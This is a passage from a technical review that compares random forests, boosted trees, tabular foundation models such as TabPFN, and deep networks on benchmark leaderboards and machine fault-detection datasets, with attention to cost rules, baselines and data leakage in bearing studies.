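CatBoost is a more serious alternative for an engineer who chooses a forest because it needs little work. With default settings, it trained in about seven seconds per 1,000 rows and scored 1432, which is 231 points above the best forest. With that lead, it should win 79% of comparisons with that forest.

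Some of the people who run TabArena also built models that compete on it. One of them helped develop RealMLP, and others helped develop TabPFN, which is described below. Their code and results are public, so rival developers can check them.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many other tables. To classify a row in a new table, it takes that row and the table's labelled rows as input and makes a prediction without changing its weights. This resembles showing a language model a few worked examples in a prompt.

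The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. *TabPFN-3.5*, the company's technical report of 14 September 2026, describes the latest version. Prior Labs trained it on a wide variety of artificial tables generated by a program. It makes predictions for a new table in the following steps.

1. The model encodes each value in two ways, by its size and by its rank among the training values in the same column. The rank keeps one extreme reading from swamping the others.
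2. It combines the encoded values of each row into a single list of 1,024 numbers.
3. It compares the new row with the labelled rows through attention, a calculation that gives each labelled row a weight according to how relevant it is.
4. It uses such weights to combine the known labels into a probability for each class. If the faulty rows have a total weight of 0.7, the probability of a fault is 0.7.
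5. It repeats the process with the table rearranged in eight different ways and averages the results.

The encoding in the first step also addresses the difficulty networks have in learning irregular patterns, a weakness that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022. The encoding passes each value through sine and cosine waves of several frequencies, so a small difference in the input can produce a large difference in the output. Grinsztajn and colleagues had suggested that encodings of this kind might help. They also noted that encoding columns separately makes a network sensitive to rotation, as trees are.

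By September 2026, foundation models dominated TabArena. Every method in the top ten was either a foundation model with default settings or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. The top entry, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which does extra computation for each prediction, scored 1910. The standard TabPFN-3.5 scored 1866, Google's TabFM scored 1780, and the tuned and ensembled RealMLP scored 1474.

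The forest's rating of 1201 is not directly comparable with 1910, because the 1201 comes from the 2025 version of the leaderboard and Elo ratings depend on all the entries in the comparison. The two versions used the same 51 datasets but different sets of entries. RealMLP's best rating fell from 1569 in 2025 to 1474 in September 2026, and LightGBM's fell from 1532 to 1404.

Prior Labs left random forests out of its table, but LightGBM's score gives a rough idea of where they would rank. In 2025 the best forest scored 1201 points, nearly the same as LightGBM at default settings, which scored 1206. In September 2026 default LightGBM had 1178 points, 732 fewer than the top entry, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking. If the forest is still level with LightGBM, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking should win about 98% of comparisons with it.

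TabPFN-3.5 is also convenient to use if the engineer has a powerful graphics processor. On one with 96 GB of memory, Prior Labs measured 1.8 seconds per 1,000 rows for fitting and 0.44 seconds per 1,000 rows for prediction. But the model's 220 million parameters would take up 440 MB at two bytes each, far more than the memory of a microcontroller like the one in the milling study by Küppers and colleagues.

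The licence is a further obstacle. Anyone may download the weights of the standard model for research and internal testing, but a company needs a commercial licence to use them in production. Prior Labs offers the Thinking version only through its online service or a commercial installation, and keeps that version's workings secret. A safety assessor could measure its accuracy but not examine how it reaches its results.

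### How large the differences are

A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins, so Erickson and colleagues also calculate how far the best method on each dataset reduces the error relative to a given model. The average reduction is 14.9% relative to the tuned and ensembled forest, 6.4% relative to RealMLP and 21.0% relative to the default forest. If the tuned and ensembled forest had an error of 10% on a typical table, the best method would have an error of about 8.5%.

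Results vary widely between datasets, which the average does not show. In the table below, the forest and the boosted trees are tuned and ensembled, and the last column gives the best result from any network, including the foundation models of 2025.

| Task | Measure | Forest | Best boosted trees | Best network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC (higher is better) | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
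| Contaminated hazelnut spread | AUC (higher is better) | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Classes of astronomical object | Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.075 |
| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 5.11 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Noise of an aerofoil | Typical error (lower is better) | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On the airline satisfaction dataset, the forest ranks a random pair of customers (one satisfied, one not) in the wrong order about seven times in a thousand, and the best models do so five times. Few users would notice the difference, but the dataset has nearly 130,000 rows, so the scores barely change from one split to the next and the forest loses consistently. These narrow losses lower its Elo rating as much as heavy defeats would.

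The aerofoil task is to predict the noise of a wing section in decibels from five physical quantities. The forest's typical error is 1.85 decibels. The best network, an earlier version of TabPFN, gets 1.07, which is 42% lower, and RealMLP gets 1.11. The networks probably do better partly because noise changes smoothly with these quantities, while each tree can only predict in flat steps. This smoothness would be the reverse of the irregular patterns that favoured trees in 2022.

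The random forest can also outperform deep networks. On the astronomical data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, it has the lowest log-loss of any single model. Log-loss measures the quality of predicted probabilities and penalizes confident mistakes most. Only AutoGluon, a system that combines many models, does better, at 0.067. On Bioresponse, a dataset with 3,751 rows and 1,776 features, the forest's AUC of 0.876 equals XGBoost's and is slightly above RealMLP's 0.875.

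Of these tasks, finding contaminants in hazelnut spread with microwave sensors is the most like fault detection. The dataset has 2,400 rows and 30 features. The forest ranks a clean sample above a contaminated one in 4% of pairs, which is only slightly better than a linear model's 4.8%. The best foundation models do so in 0.8% of pairs, and the plain network in the Elo table does so in 1.3%. Since the plain network isn't pretrained, pretraining accounts for only a small part of the foundation models' lead over the forest. TabArena also includes a dataset of truck faults, which the next section discusses.

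### Grouped and very large tables

TabArena leaves out data with a time order or groups of related rows, so its results show how well models predict new rows from the same source as the training rows. A company that installs a detector on a new pump needs to know how well it works on a source that was not in the training data.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called BeyondArena to cover such cases. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual label for data that one can split at random. The benchmark contains 142 datasets, selected from 1,128, that range from 155 rows to more than a million. It splits each dataset at random, by time or by group, depending on the application. A grouped split keeps all rows from one patient, hospital or machine on the same side. The results came out in June 2026, before TabPFN-3.5.

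The benchmark included eight conventional models and three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). Purucker and colleagues again used Elo ratings but this time fixed default XGBoost at 1000, so the ratings are not comparable with TabArena's.

| Model | Elo on all 142 datasets |
| --- | --- |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1208 |
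| TabICLv2 | 1205 |
| XGBoost, default | 1000 |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 962 |
| Random forest, tuned | 945 |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 889 |
| Random forest, default | 875 |

The forest also trailed on the more varied data. Its best version was 321 points behind RealMLP, which should beat it in about 86% of comparisons, nearly the same share as on TabArena. It scored slightly below default XGBoost, though the margins of error overlap. The default forest was about level with a tuned linear model. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 19.4% lower than the best forest's.

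Foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. Purucker and colleagues took the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries on each dataset and estimated how much each property of the data changed it. Only two properties had a clear effect. More than 100,000 training rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places, and a grouped split worsened it by 5.9. Foundation models also did badly on data split by time, but that was because more than half of those datasets were very large.

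Both properties are common in fault detection. A sensor that records one window per second produces 100,000 rows in less than 28 hours, although neighbouring windows are so similar that an engineer could discard most of them. A detector meant for new machines requires a grouped split by definition.

TabPFN-3.5 closed much of this gap. According to Prior Labs, it ranks first on BeyondArena overall, and the Thinking version beats RealMLP on 79% of splits. Tuned and ensembled networks are still ahead on grouped data, on data split by time and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. When those very large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on grouped data and data split by time. Prior Labs had added artificial tables to its training data, in which the rows to predict came from a different group than the labelled rows.

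The result for grouped data also depends on whether the data include the column that identifies the group. Purucker and colleagues had removed this column from grouped datasets where each row has its own label, to keep models from relying on it too heavily, but Prior Labs restored it for its own models. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, this raised TabPFN-3.5 from 1240 to 1288 points and from sixth place to first. With larger tables included, it rose from 1187 to 1267 points and from ninth place to fourth.

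For machines, this column would hold the serial number, which an engineer normally knows. A new machine's number does not occur in the training data, so the model cannot use it to look up the answer, but the column shows which training rows belong together. Prior Labs argues that conventional models already benefit from the groups during tuning, because the validation splits keep each group together. It tried giving the column to the default versions of other models, and apart from TabPFN models, only TabFM improved. It did not try this with the tuned versions.

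The choice of split can also change which model appears best. Purucker and colleagues ranked the models on two of the grouped datasets, once with grouped splits and once with random splits. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order. This means that about a quarter of all pairs of models swapped places on the first dataset and a fifth on the second. An engineer who picks a model by its score on a random split may therefore pick the wrong one for a machine that was not in the training data.

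## Which is more accurate on fault data?

Neither random forests nor deep networks are consistently more accurate on fault data. When both are trained on the same table of well-chosen features, their accuracy is usually similar. When the network is trained on the raw signal instead, which method is more accurate depends largely on how well an engineer can describe the effects of a fault in advance.

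### Faults in truck air-pressure systems

Scania, the Swedish truck maker, released one of the most widely used fault datasets for a competition in 2016. Contestants had to detect failures of one component in a heavy truck's air-pressure system, which supplies compressed air for braking and changing gear. According to Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), the training set has 60,000 rows, 1,000 of them failures of that component. The test set has 16,000 rows. Taghandiki, Dallakehnejad and Rahimi Asiabaraki (2024), in *Reducing Air Pressure System Repair Costs in Scania Trucks through Deep Learning*, count 375 failures among them.

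The remaining rows come from trucks with a failure outside the air-pressure system, not from healthy trucks. A classifier trained on this table therefore learns to tell air-pressure faults from other faults, which is closer to diagnosis than to detection. Its score is a poor guide to how often it would raise an alarm on a healthy truck.

Each row has 170 features, whose names Scania replaced with codes. Some are counters and the rest are bins of seven histograms. A histogram of outside temperature, for example, could have one column for readings below −20 degrees, one for −20 to 0, one for 0 to 20 and one for anything warmer. Such columns record how much cold weather a truck has been through but not when. As *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) points out, the table holds no information about how the variables changed over time. A recurrent or convolutional network therefore has no sequence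 to learn from, and a forest loses no information by working on a table.

### What one missed fault costs

Scania scored the entries by cost. A needless check by a mechanic cost 10, and a missed fault, which could lead to a breakdown, cost 500. The table shows the three best entries, along with two policies that need no model.

| Entry | False alarms | Missed faults | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
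| First place | 542 | 9 | 9,920 |
| Second place | 490 | 12 | 10,900 |
| Third place | 398 | 15 | 11,480 |
| Check every truck | 15,625 | 0 | 156,250 |
| Check no truck | 0 | 375 | 187,500 |

The winning entry caught 366 of the 375 faults, a recall of 97.6%. Its precision was only 40%, because 542 of its 908 alarms were false, but under the cost rule a missed fault costs 500 and a false alarm only 10. If a truck has the fault with probability p, the expected cost is 500p without a check and 10(1 − p) with one. These are equal at p = 10/510, or just under 2%, so a forest of 500 trees should raise an alarm when as few as ten trees vote "faulty", provided that the share of votes is a good estimate of the probability. If a missed fault cost 5,000, as it might where it endangered people, the threshold would drop to about 0.2%, or one vote.

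The top three places are weak evidence about which method was best. First place beat second by 980. It missed three fewer faults, which saved 1,500, but raised 52 more false alarms, which cost 520. The first-place entry missed nine faults, and with a different sample of trucks it could easily have missed six or twelve.

The runner-up was a random forest. Gondek, Hafner and Sampson (2016), in *Prediction of Failures in the Air Pressure System of Scania Trucks*, made new features from the histograms, ranked the features using random subsets of them, and tuned a forest on the best ones.

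The winner was probably a forest too, but I would not treat that as settled. Neither Scania's documentation nor the abstract of the winners' paper, *IDA 2016 Industrial Challenge* (Costa and Nascimento, 2016), names the method. Taghandiki and colleagues report that the winners tried five kinds of model and got their highest accuracy, 92.5%, from a random forest. That figure looks like a misquotation, since the winning entry classified 96.6% of the test rows correctly, and Costa and Nascimento give 92.56% as their best classifier's reduction in cost compared with random guessing.

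### The same trucks with a worse forest

Taghandiki and colleagues compared methods on the same data and got a very different result for the forest. They cut the 170 features to 21 and trained a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, along with five older methods. Their recall and precision figures are enough to calculate what three of the models would have cost under Scania's rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Faults caught, of 375 | False alarms | Cost |
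| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | 98.7% | 238 | 77 | 69,270 |
| Random forest | 98.0% | 65 | 10 | 155,100 |
| Naive Bayes | 96.9% | 323 | 444 | 30,440 |

On these figures the network is far better than the forest, which caught only 17% of the faults and would have cost nearly as much as checking every truck. But the forest of Gondek and colleagues cost one fourteenth as much as this forest on the same test set. The most likely reason for the difference is the alarm threshold. If an alarm needs half the votes, and only one training row in 60 is a fault, a forest will raise no alarm for most doubtful trucks. The first forest's very few false alarms fit that explanation. Its gap with the network is therefore probably due to where the two thresholds happened to be set.

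Accuracy was also a bad guide to cost. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class, had the lowest accuracy of the six models and the lowest cost. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 97.7% accurate, more than both naive Bayes and the winner of the competition.

### TabArena's scores for the truck data

The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it gives a fairer comparison. TabArena includes the Scania table, although its maintainers merged the training and test sets before splitting the rows again. These are the AUCs from the 2025 version.

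| Model | Default | Tuned and ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.993 | not tuned |
| TabM (network) | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| ModernNCA (network) | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, each | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| RealMLP (network) | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| TorchMLP (plain network) | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| FastAIMLP (plain network) | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.991 | 0.991 |
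| ExtraTrees (a forest with random cut-offs) | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| TabDPT (foundation model) | 0.990 | not tuned |
| Linear model | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.910 | 0.979 |

The forest scores near the bottom, but the differences are tiny. It ranks a faulty truck below a non-faulty one in about ten pairs per thousand, compared with seven for the best models. A single model's scores typically varied by about 0.002 between splits. Tuning improved all the ordinary networks but not the forest.

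A linear model, which only adds up weighted features, scores 0.001 below the forest. The counters and histograms that Scania's experts selected evidently separate most of the faults already, so a more complex classifier can add little. The remaining differences could still matter in a workshop, because Scania's rule depends only on the few thresholds that catch nearly every fault. TabArena did not calculate the cost under that rule.

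Scania's newer dataset, on an unnamed engine part called Component X, does keep the readings in time order. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, assumed that wear never decreases and represented it as a series that can only rise or stay level. They then left most of the modelling to AutoML, software that automatically searches for a good model and settings. Their method had a lower cost than the best earlier approaches on this dataset.

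### Leads of three rows

In *Random Forest-Based Machine Failure Prediction*, Yang and Wang (2025) compared twelve models on two public tables of maintenance data. They concluded that the random forest consistently did best, with 99.5% accuracy and 99.5% recall on the larger table.

That table has 9,999 rows, 3.4% of them failures, with columns such as air temperature, rotation speed, torque and tool wear. Its readings are synthetic. The smaller table has 943 rows of readings from sensors, including ones for air quality, ultrasound, current and temperature. Yang and Wang's deep models were a multilayer network and a transformer. They tried different settings for each model, such as 100, 200 or 500 trees for the forest, and added artificial failures to the training data to balance the classes.

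The forest's 99.5% recall is the share of all test rows it classified correctly, not the share of failures it caught. Yang and Wang used weighted recall, which averages the recall for each class in proportion to class size. If a class has n of the N rows and c of them are classified correctly, its recall is c/n and its weight is n/N. It therefore contributes c/N, and the sum over all classes is always equal to accuracy. On this table, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 96.6%. The forest made about 15 errors on some 3,000 test rows, which included roughly 100 failures. It caught between 85% and 100% of the failures, depending on how many of the errors were missed failures.

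The forest's lead was also very small. It made 15 errors against 16 for XGBoost and 18 for the multilayer network. On the smaller table, it got 252 rows right and the network 249. When Yang and Wang repeated the test on five different splits, the order changed:

| Model | Larger table | Smaller table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer network | 99.49% | 90.15% |
| XGBoost | 99.44% | 90.15% |
| Random forest | 99.39% | 91.67% |
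| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.23% | 92.42% |

The network now leads on the larger table. Linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates the classes with a flat boundary, leads on the smaller one. Nearly all of these gaps are smaller than the variation between splits. The forest was significantly better than a support vector machine, naive Bayes and logistic regression, but Yang and Wang list no significant difference between the forest and the multilayer network or XGBoost.

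The transformer was less accurate than the forest on both tables, scoring 99.25% and 85.71% on the original split. I'd give this little weight, because the transformer was probably tested on different rows from the other models. Their scores imply a test set of 283 or 284 rows, and no whole number of correct predictions out of either total gives 85.71%. The transformer also had no sequence to process, since each row stands alone.

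The study has other problems. It puts the failure rate in the smaller table at about 10%. At that rate, a detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate than all twelve models on the original split, but the precision figures suggest that the true rate is much higher. Yang and Wang also state that they removed the product's identification number to prevent leakage, yet it appears near the top of a tree they print from their forest. The two tables are reasonable evidence that a forest is competitive on ready-made features, but they do not show that it is better than a network.

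### One current signal, two kinds of input

In the comparisons so far, the forest and the network were given the same kind of table. In *The Choice of AI Matters*, Odyurt, Sapra and Pimentel instead gave a forest engineered features and a convolutional network something close to the raw signal. They studied cyber-physical systems, or machines run by embedded computers. Their test device was a small single-board computer that repeatedly loaded and processed images while a logger recorded its electrical current. The models had to tell normal operation from a broken cooling fan and from an unstable power supply. Each condition had the same number of experiments.

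For the forest, they prepared the signal as follows.

1. Cut the current readings into phases, such as loading an image or processing it.
2. Add up the readings within each phase, so that the curve always rises.
3. Fit the curve with a quadratic function, y = b₂x² + b₁x + b₀.
4. Average the fitted curves from normal runs to get a reference curve.
5. Measure how far each new curve departs from the reference.

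The resulting table held the coefficients, the duration of the phase and the measures of departure. The network instead received slices of 50 or 100 readings with their timestamps, but no information about phases. Odyurt and colleagues tuned it extensively, varying the slice size, the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the number and size of its layers. The best version had six convolutional layers.

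The forest classified 99.23% of cases correctly and the network 94.85%, so the network made nearly seven times as many errors. A single decision tree using the same features as the forest reached 99.15%, only 0.08 percentage points lower, so almost all of the forest's advantage over the network came from the features.

The two models also received different amounts of signal. The forest's features summarised a whole phase, while the network processed one short slice at a time. A fault that makes a task run longer is obvious from the phase's duration but may not show in a slice of 50 readings. Combining the network's predictions for all the slices of an image might have narrowed the gap.

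The forest's advantage took a lot of preparation. Computing its features took about 57 hours, compared with 43 minutes for preparing the network's slices. Training the forest then took a third of a second, while training the network took 67 hours on an ordinary processor or five on a graphics card. With a graphics card, the network was ready in about six hours in total, far sooner than the forest. These times exclude what Odyurt and colleagues describe as the vast human work of finding out which phases and measures reveal the faults. Somebody may have to repeat that work for each new kind of fault, whereas the network only needs retraining. However, the network's procedure had no comparison with a reference curve, in which a poor fit can reveal a kind of fault that nobody has seen before.

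### Two simple limits on helicopter sensors

Engineered features can work well enough that even a random forest is unnecessary. Wang, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Is deep learning superior to traditional techniques in machine health monitoring applications*, tested this on vibration recordings from Airbus helicopters, where the task was to find faulty sensors. Each recording lasts one minute at 1,024 readings a second. The training set has 1,677 recordings, all from healthy sensors, so an ordinary random forest classifier, which needs examples of faults, could not learn from it. The test set has 297 recordings from healthy sensors and 297 from faulty ones.

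Airbus had used the data in a 2019 competition with 140 teams. Fujitsu won with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial signals and another learns to tell them from real ones. Its F1 score was 93%. F1 combines recall and precision as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts faults caught, FP false alarms and FN faults missed. Another team later scored 91% with an autoencoder that worked on images of how the strength of each frequency changed over time. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction counts as a sign of a fault.

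Wang and colleagues used only the mean and standard deviation of each recording. They set a lower and an upper limit for each, which excluded a chosen percentage of the healthy training recordings. A test recording counted as faulty if either value fell outside its limits.

| Training recordings outside each pair of limits | Faults caught, of 297 | False alarms, of 297 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
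| 1% | 265 | 4 | 93.6% |
| 3% | 290 | 9 | 97.3% |
| 5% | 296 | 23 | 96.1% |

All three versions did at least as well as the winning network. The method works because common sensor faults, such as bias and stuck readings, show up directly in the mean or the standard deviation. In one difficult group, 33 faulty recordings had unusually low standard deviations. Wang and colleagues achieved a best F1 of 93.5% without a lower limit on the standard deviation and 98.3% with one. An autoencoder may have trouble with such recordings because a nearly flat line is easy to reconstruct.

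The comparison was not entirely fair. The competitors had to submit their models before Airbus released the test data, while Wang and colleagues concede that they could have seen it before they designed their method. They point out that the 5% limits come from the training data alone and need no fine-tuning, but this is not true of the choice of features. When they replaced the standard deviation with skewness, which measures how lopsided the readings are, F1 fell to between 91.9% and 93.6%, about level with the networks. Adding up the distances of three features from their typical values gave only about 90%. However, most engineers would try the mean and standard deviation first.

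The study tested no forest, so it does not show that a forest beats a deep network. It shows why a comparison needs a baseline, a simpler method that a more complex one must beat to justify its use. An F1 of 93% won an international competition, and without the two limits readers would have no reason to suspect that the score was modest for this task. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers on deep learning for machine monitoring include a traditional method wherever possible. Forests should also be compared with a simpler method, given how close a linear model came on the Scania data.

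### Signals on which networks win

Deep networks have also done very well on vibration and other sensor signals. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Shao and others that turns each signal into an image of its frequencies over time and passes it to a network already trained on other data. The researchers retrained the network's upper layers on labelled faults. Accuracy was close to 100% on each of three datasets, which held 6,000 recordings from induction motors, 9,000 from gearboxes and 5,000 from bearings. On the gearboxes it reached 99.64%, up from an earlier best of 94.8%. Such near-perfect scores may partly reflect overlap between training and test data, which the next section examines.

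In another case, Zhao and others predicted the wear of a cutting tool from raw sensor readings. Their network combined convolutional layers with an LSTM that processed the sequence forwards and backwards, and it outperformed several of the strongest methods then available. Neither result establishes that a network beat a random forest, because Wang and colleagues describe the weaker methods only in general terms. But both show that a network can find useful patterns without an engineer specifying them.

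### Who supplies the features

Differences in how the useful patterns in the signal were found help explain these results. For the Scania data, the company's experts found them, and almost any classifier then worked well. For the current signal, the researchers found them by dividing the readings into phases and fitting curves. In the tool-wear study, the network learned them.

A forest needs this help because it treats each column separately. Suppose each row holds 1,000 raw vibration readings, and a damaged bearing produces a knock at reading 200 in one window and at reading 350 in the next. A tree that learns to test column 200 will miss the knock in the second window, so the forest would need examples of knocks at every position. A convolutional network finds the knock at any position because it applies the same filters across the whole window. An engineer can solve this for the forest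 by adding a kurtosis column, but that requires knowing that damaged bearings knock.

Slow faults raise the same issue. In a chemical plant such as the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, a reactor's temperature might rise slowly for hours while every reading stays within its normal range. A forest given only the current readings cannot distinguish a steady 120 degrees from 120 degrees and rising. A recurrent network can learn the difference from the sequence of readings, and a forest can learn it if the engineer adds a column for the change over the past hour. Comparing a recurrent network with a forest that lacks this column would mostly measure the value of the missing information.

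A forest on engineered features is therefore a strong choice for faults whose physics is well understood, especially when there are few labelled examples. A network on raw signals is more useful when the fault's effects are unknown or hard to put into a formula, and when thousands of labelled recordings are available.

Odyurt and colleagues tested the forest only on engineered features and the network only on slices of signal. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of its input would require testing both models on both inputs. Since a single tree did almost as well as the forest, a small network would probably also have come close to 99% on the engineered features.

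## Do the reported scores hold for new machines and rare faults?

Reported scores mostly do not hold for new machines or rare faults. Many published scores near 100% come from tests on bearings, and often recordings, that were also used in training. Both forests and deep networks lose much of their accuracy on new bearings, and results differ on which loses more. When faults are rare, even a detector with excellent recall can raise a hundred false alarms for every real one.

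### Near-copies in training and test data

Suppose an engineer cuts a ten-second recording of a damaged bearing into 58 windows, each about a sixth of a second long, then randomly assigns 80% of all windows to training and 20% to testing. A test window from the middle of the recording has a 1 − 0.2², or 96%, chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. That neighbour comes from the same bearing at the same speed and has the same label. A model can therefore score well by recognising the recording, without learning what damage looks like in general. This problem, which also affects a forest's out-of-bag error, is a form of leakage, meaning that the training data contain clues to the test answers that would not be available in real use.

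Keeping each recording whole is not enough if one bearing appears in several recordings. Every bearing vibrates a little differently because of how it was made and mounted, so a model may learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, used artificial data to show that testing on bearings from the training set can rank models wrongly. Each of 48 simulated bearings had three weak features that indicated a fault and one strong feature that identified the bearing. The fault features averaged 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule based on the fault features raises an alarm when their mean exceeds 0.75, and it is 90.3% accurate. Logistic regression, a linear model, exceeded that accuracy when the test windows came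 from bearings in the training set, which it could only do by using the feature that identified each bearing. It also scored higher than a shallow decision tree on that test, but on new bearings the tree was more accurate once the training set had at least four bearings.

### The Case Western Reserve bearings

The most widely used data on bearing faults come from Case Western Reserve University. Researchers there used electric sparks to cut pits into the inner race, outer race or ball of motor bearings. The pits were 7, 14, 21 or 28 thousandths of an inch across. The researchers mounted the bearings at the drive end or the fan end of a motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads.

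Each combination of pit size, fault type and motor end corresponds to one faulty bearing, so splitting the data by load puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets. The dataset also has only one pair of healthy bearings, which makes it poorly suited to measuring false alarms on new healthy bearings.

Leaky splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) included a forest of 200 trees among its baselines and tested on a stratified 20% of the Case Western data. Stratifying keeps the fault types in proportion but can still put windows from the same bearing in both the training and test sets.

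Such tests may also have helped make deep networks popular. In *FaultNet* (2020), a forest was the best of the conventional models on an 80–20 split of the Case Western data. The researchers could not raise its accuracy above 90%, so they turned to deep learning. Vieira and colleagues suspect that part of the networks' reported advantage in this field comes from their greater capacity to memorise.

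Several groups have re-split the Case Western data so that no faulty bearing appears in both the training and test sets. *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) compares a split by load with a split by pit size. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports the resulting accuracies. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) compares a random split with one that trains on drive-end bearings and tests on fan-end bearings. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) holds out one load in one test and all drive-end bearings with 0.021-inch pits in another.

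| Model and study | Measure | Same bearings in training and test | New faulty bearings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks (Hendriks and colleagues) | Accuracy | 95% | 53% |
| Support vector machine (Abburi and colleagues) | Accuracy | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| Naive Bayes (Abburi and colleagues) | Accuracy | 85.8% | 69.5% |
| Convolutional network, raw signal (Vieira and colleagues) | AUC | 1.00 | 0.63 |
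| Convolutional network, raw signal (Knap and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Random forest (Knap and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. With three equally common classes, a model that gave every window the same label would score 0.17, and the forest scored barely higher. The load test had four classes and the pit test three, and their training data also differed, so leakage is not the only cause of the drop in the last two rows.

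Vieira and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training each network once and changing only the test recordings. The fall from 1.00 to 0.63 therefore cannot be due to a smaller or less varied training set. They tested only networks, so the experiment has no comparable figure for random forests.

Abburi and colleagues tested a random forest on the new bearings, and it performed poorly. On two of the three feature sets, it separated faulty from normal windows with 85.7% accuracy, but its average recall over the two classes was exactly 50%. If 180 of the 210 test windows were faulty, a model that labelled every window faulty would get the same scores. For naming the fault, the forest's best accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 62.4% for a multilayer network and 70.0% for a support vector machine.

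### Forests and networks on new bearings

Vieira and colleagues also compared a forest with a convolutional network on four datasets, always testing on bearings absent from training. The forest's features included root mean square, kurtosis and the strength of the vibration at each bearing part's fault frequency, the rate at which damage to that part would cause knocks. Calculating these frequencies requires the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. The network received the raw signal, its frequency spectrum or its envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat. The table gives AUCs averaged over the fault types and 100 splits.

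| Dataset | Forest | Network, raw signal | Network, best input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case Western Reserve | 0.851 | 0.632 | 0.745 (envelope) |
| Hanoi | 0.805 | 0.769 | 0.769 (raw) |
| Paderborn | 0.698 | 0.551 | 0.796 (envelope) |
| Ottawa | 0.856 | 0.907 | 0.931 (frequency) |

Each method scores higher on two datasets. If the network gets only the raw signal, the forest leads on three. On Paderborn, the network overtook the forest only after the researchers converted the signal into a form that engineers designed for finding bearing damage. The scores also varied widely with the choice of bearings. The standard deviation of the forest's score across splits was 0.06 on the Hanoi data, which is larger than its lead there, and 0.16 on Paderborn.

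Vieira and colleagues suggest that networks need a wide variety of bearings to stop them from memorising individual ones. Their Ottawa result fits this explanation. That dataset has 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy and at two stages of damage, so a model cannot tell whether a bearing is healthy just by recognising it. Including the test bearings in training therefore raised the raw-signal network's AUC only from 0.87 to 0.90. The Paderborn result fits less well, because the researchers used only 17 bearings from that dataset and the network still scored higher.

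On all four datasets, results improved when the training set contained more bearings. On the Ottawa data, the researchers held the total amount of training constant, so the improvement there came from the greater variety of bearings. To improve a detector, an owner should therefore record more machines before recording the same ones for longer.

### Changed operating conditions

A detector may also operate at loads, temperatures or speeds that were absent from its training data. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider tested this on seven tasks in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring* (Journal of Sensors and Sensor Systems, 2025). They tested every model twice, once with random splits and once by leaving out a whole group of recordings at a time.

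| Task | Classes | Group left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case Western bearings | 4 | One of four loads |
| Paderborn bearings | 2 | One of four operating conditions |
| Hydraulic valve | 4 | One of three cooler settings |
| Hydraulic accumulator | 4 | One of three cooler settings |
| Wear of an electromechanical axis | 5 | One of four devices |
| Damage to a carbon-fibre plate | 2 | One of four damage positions |
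| Naphthalene in a gas sample | 6 | One of three ethanol levels |

The study tested 70 feature-based methods, which combined seven ways to extract features, five ways to select them and two classifiers. The classifiers were a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, so the study did not test random forests. It also tested four kinds of deep network, using software to search for good settings for each.

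With random splits, all the models were nearly perfect on five of the seven tasks. When a group was left out, only a few models stayed nearly perfect, and only on the hydraulic valve and the Case Western bearings. The Case Western result is less impressive than it looks, because leaving out a load still leaves every bearing in the training set. On the axis, where the test device was new, every method dropped almost to the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes.

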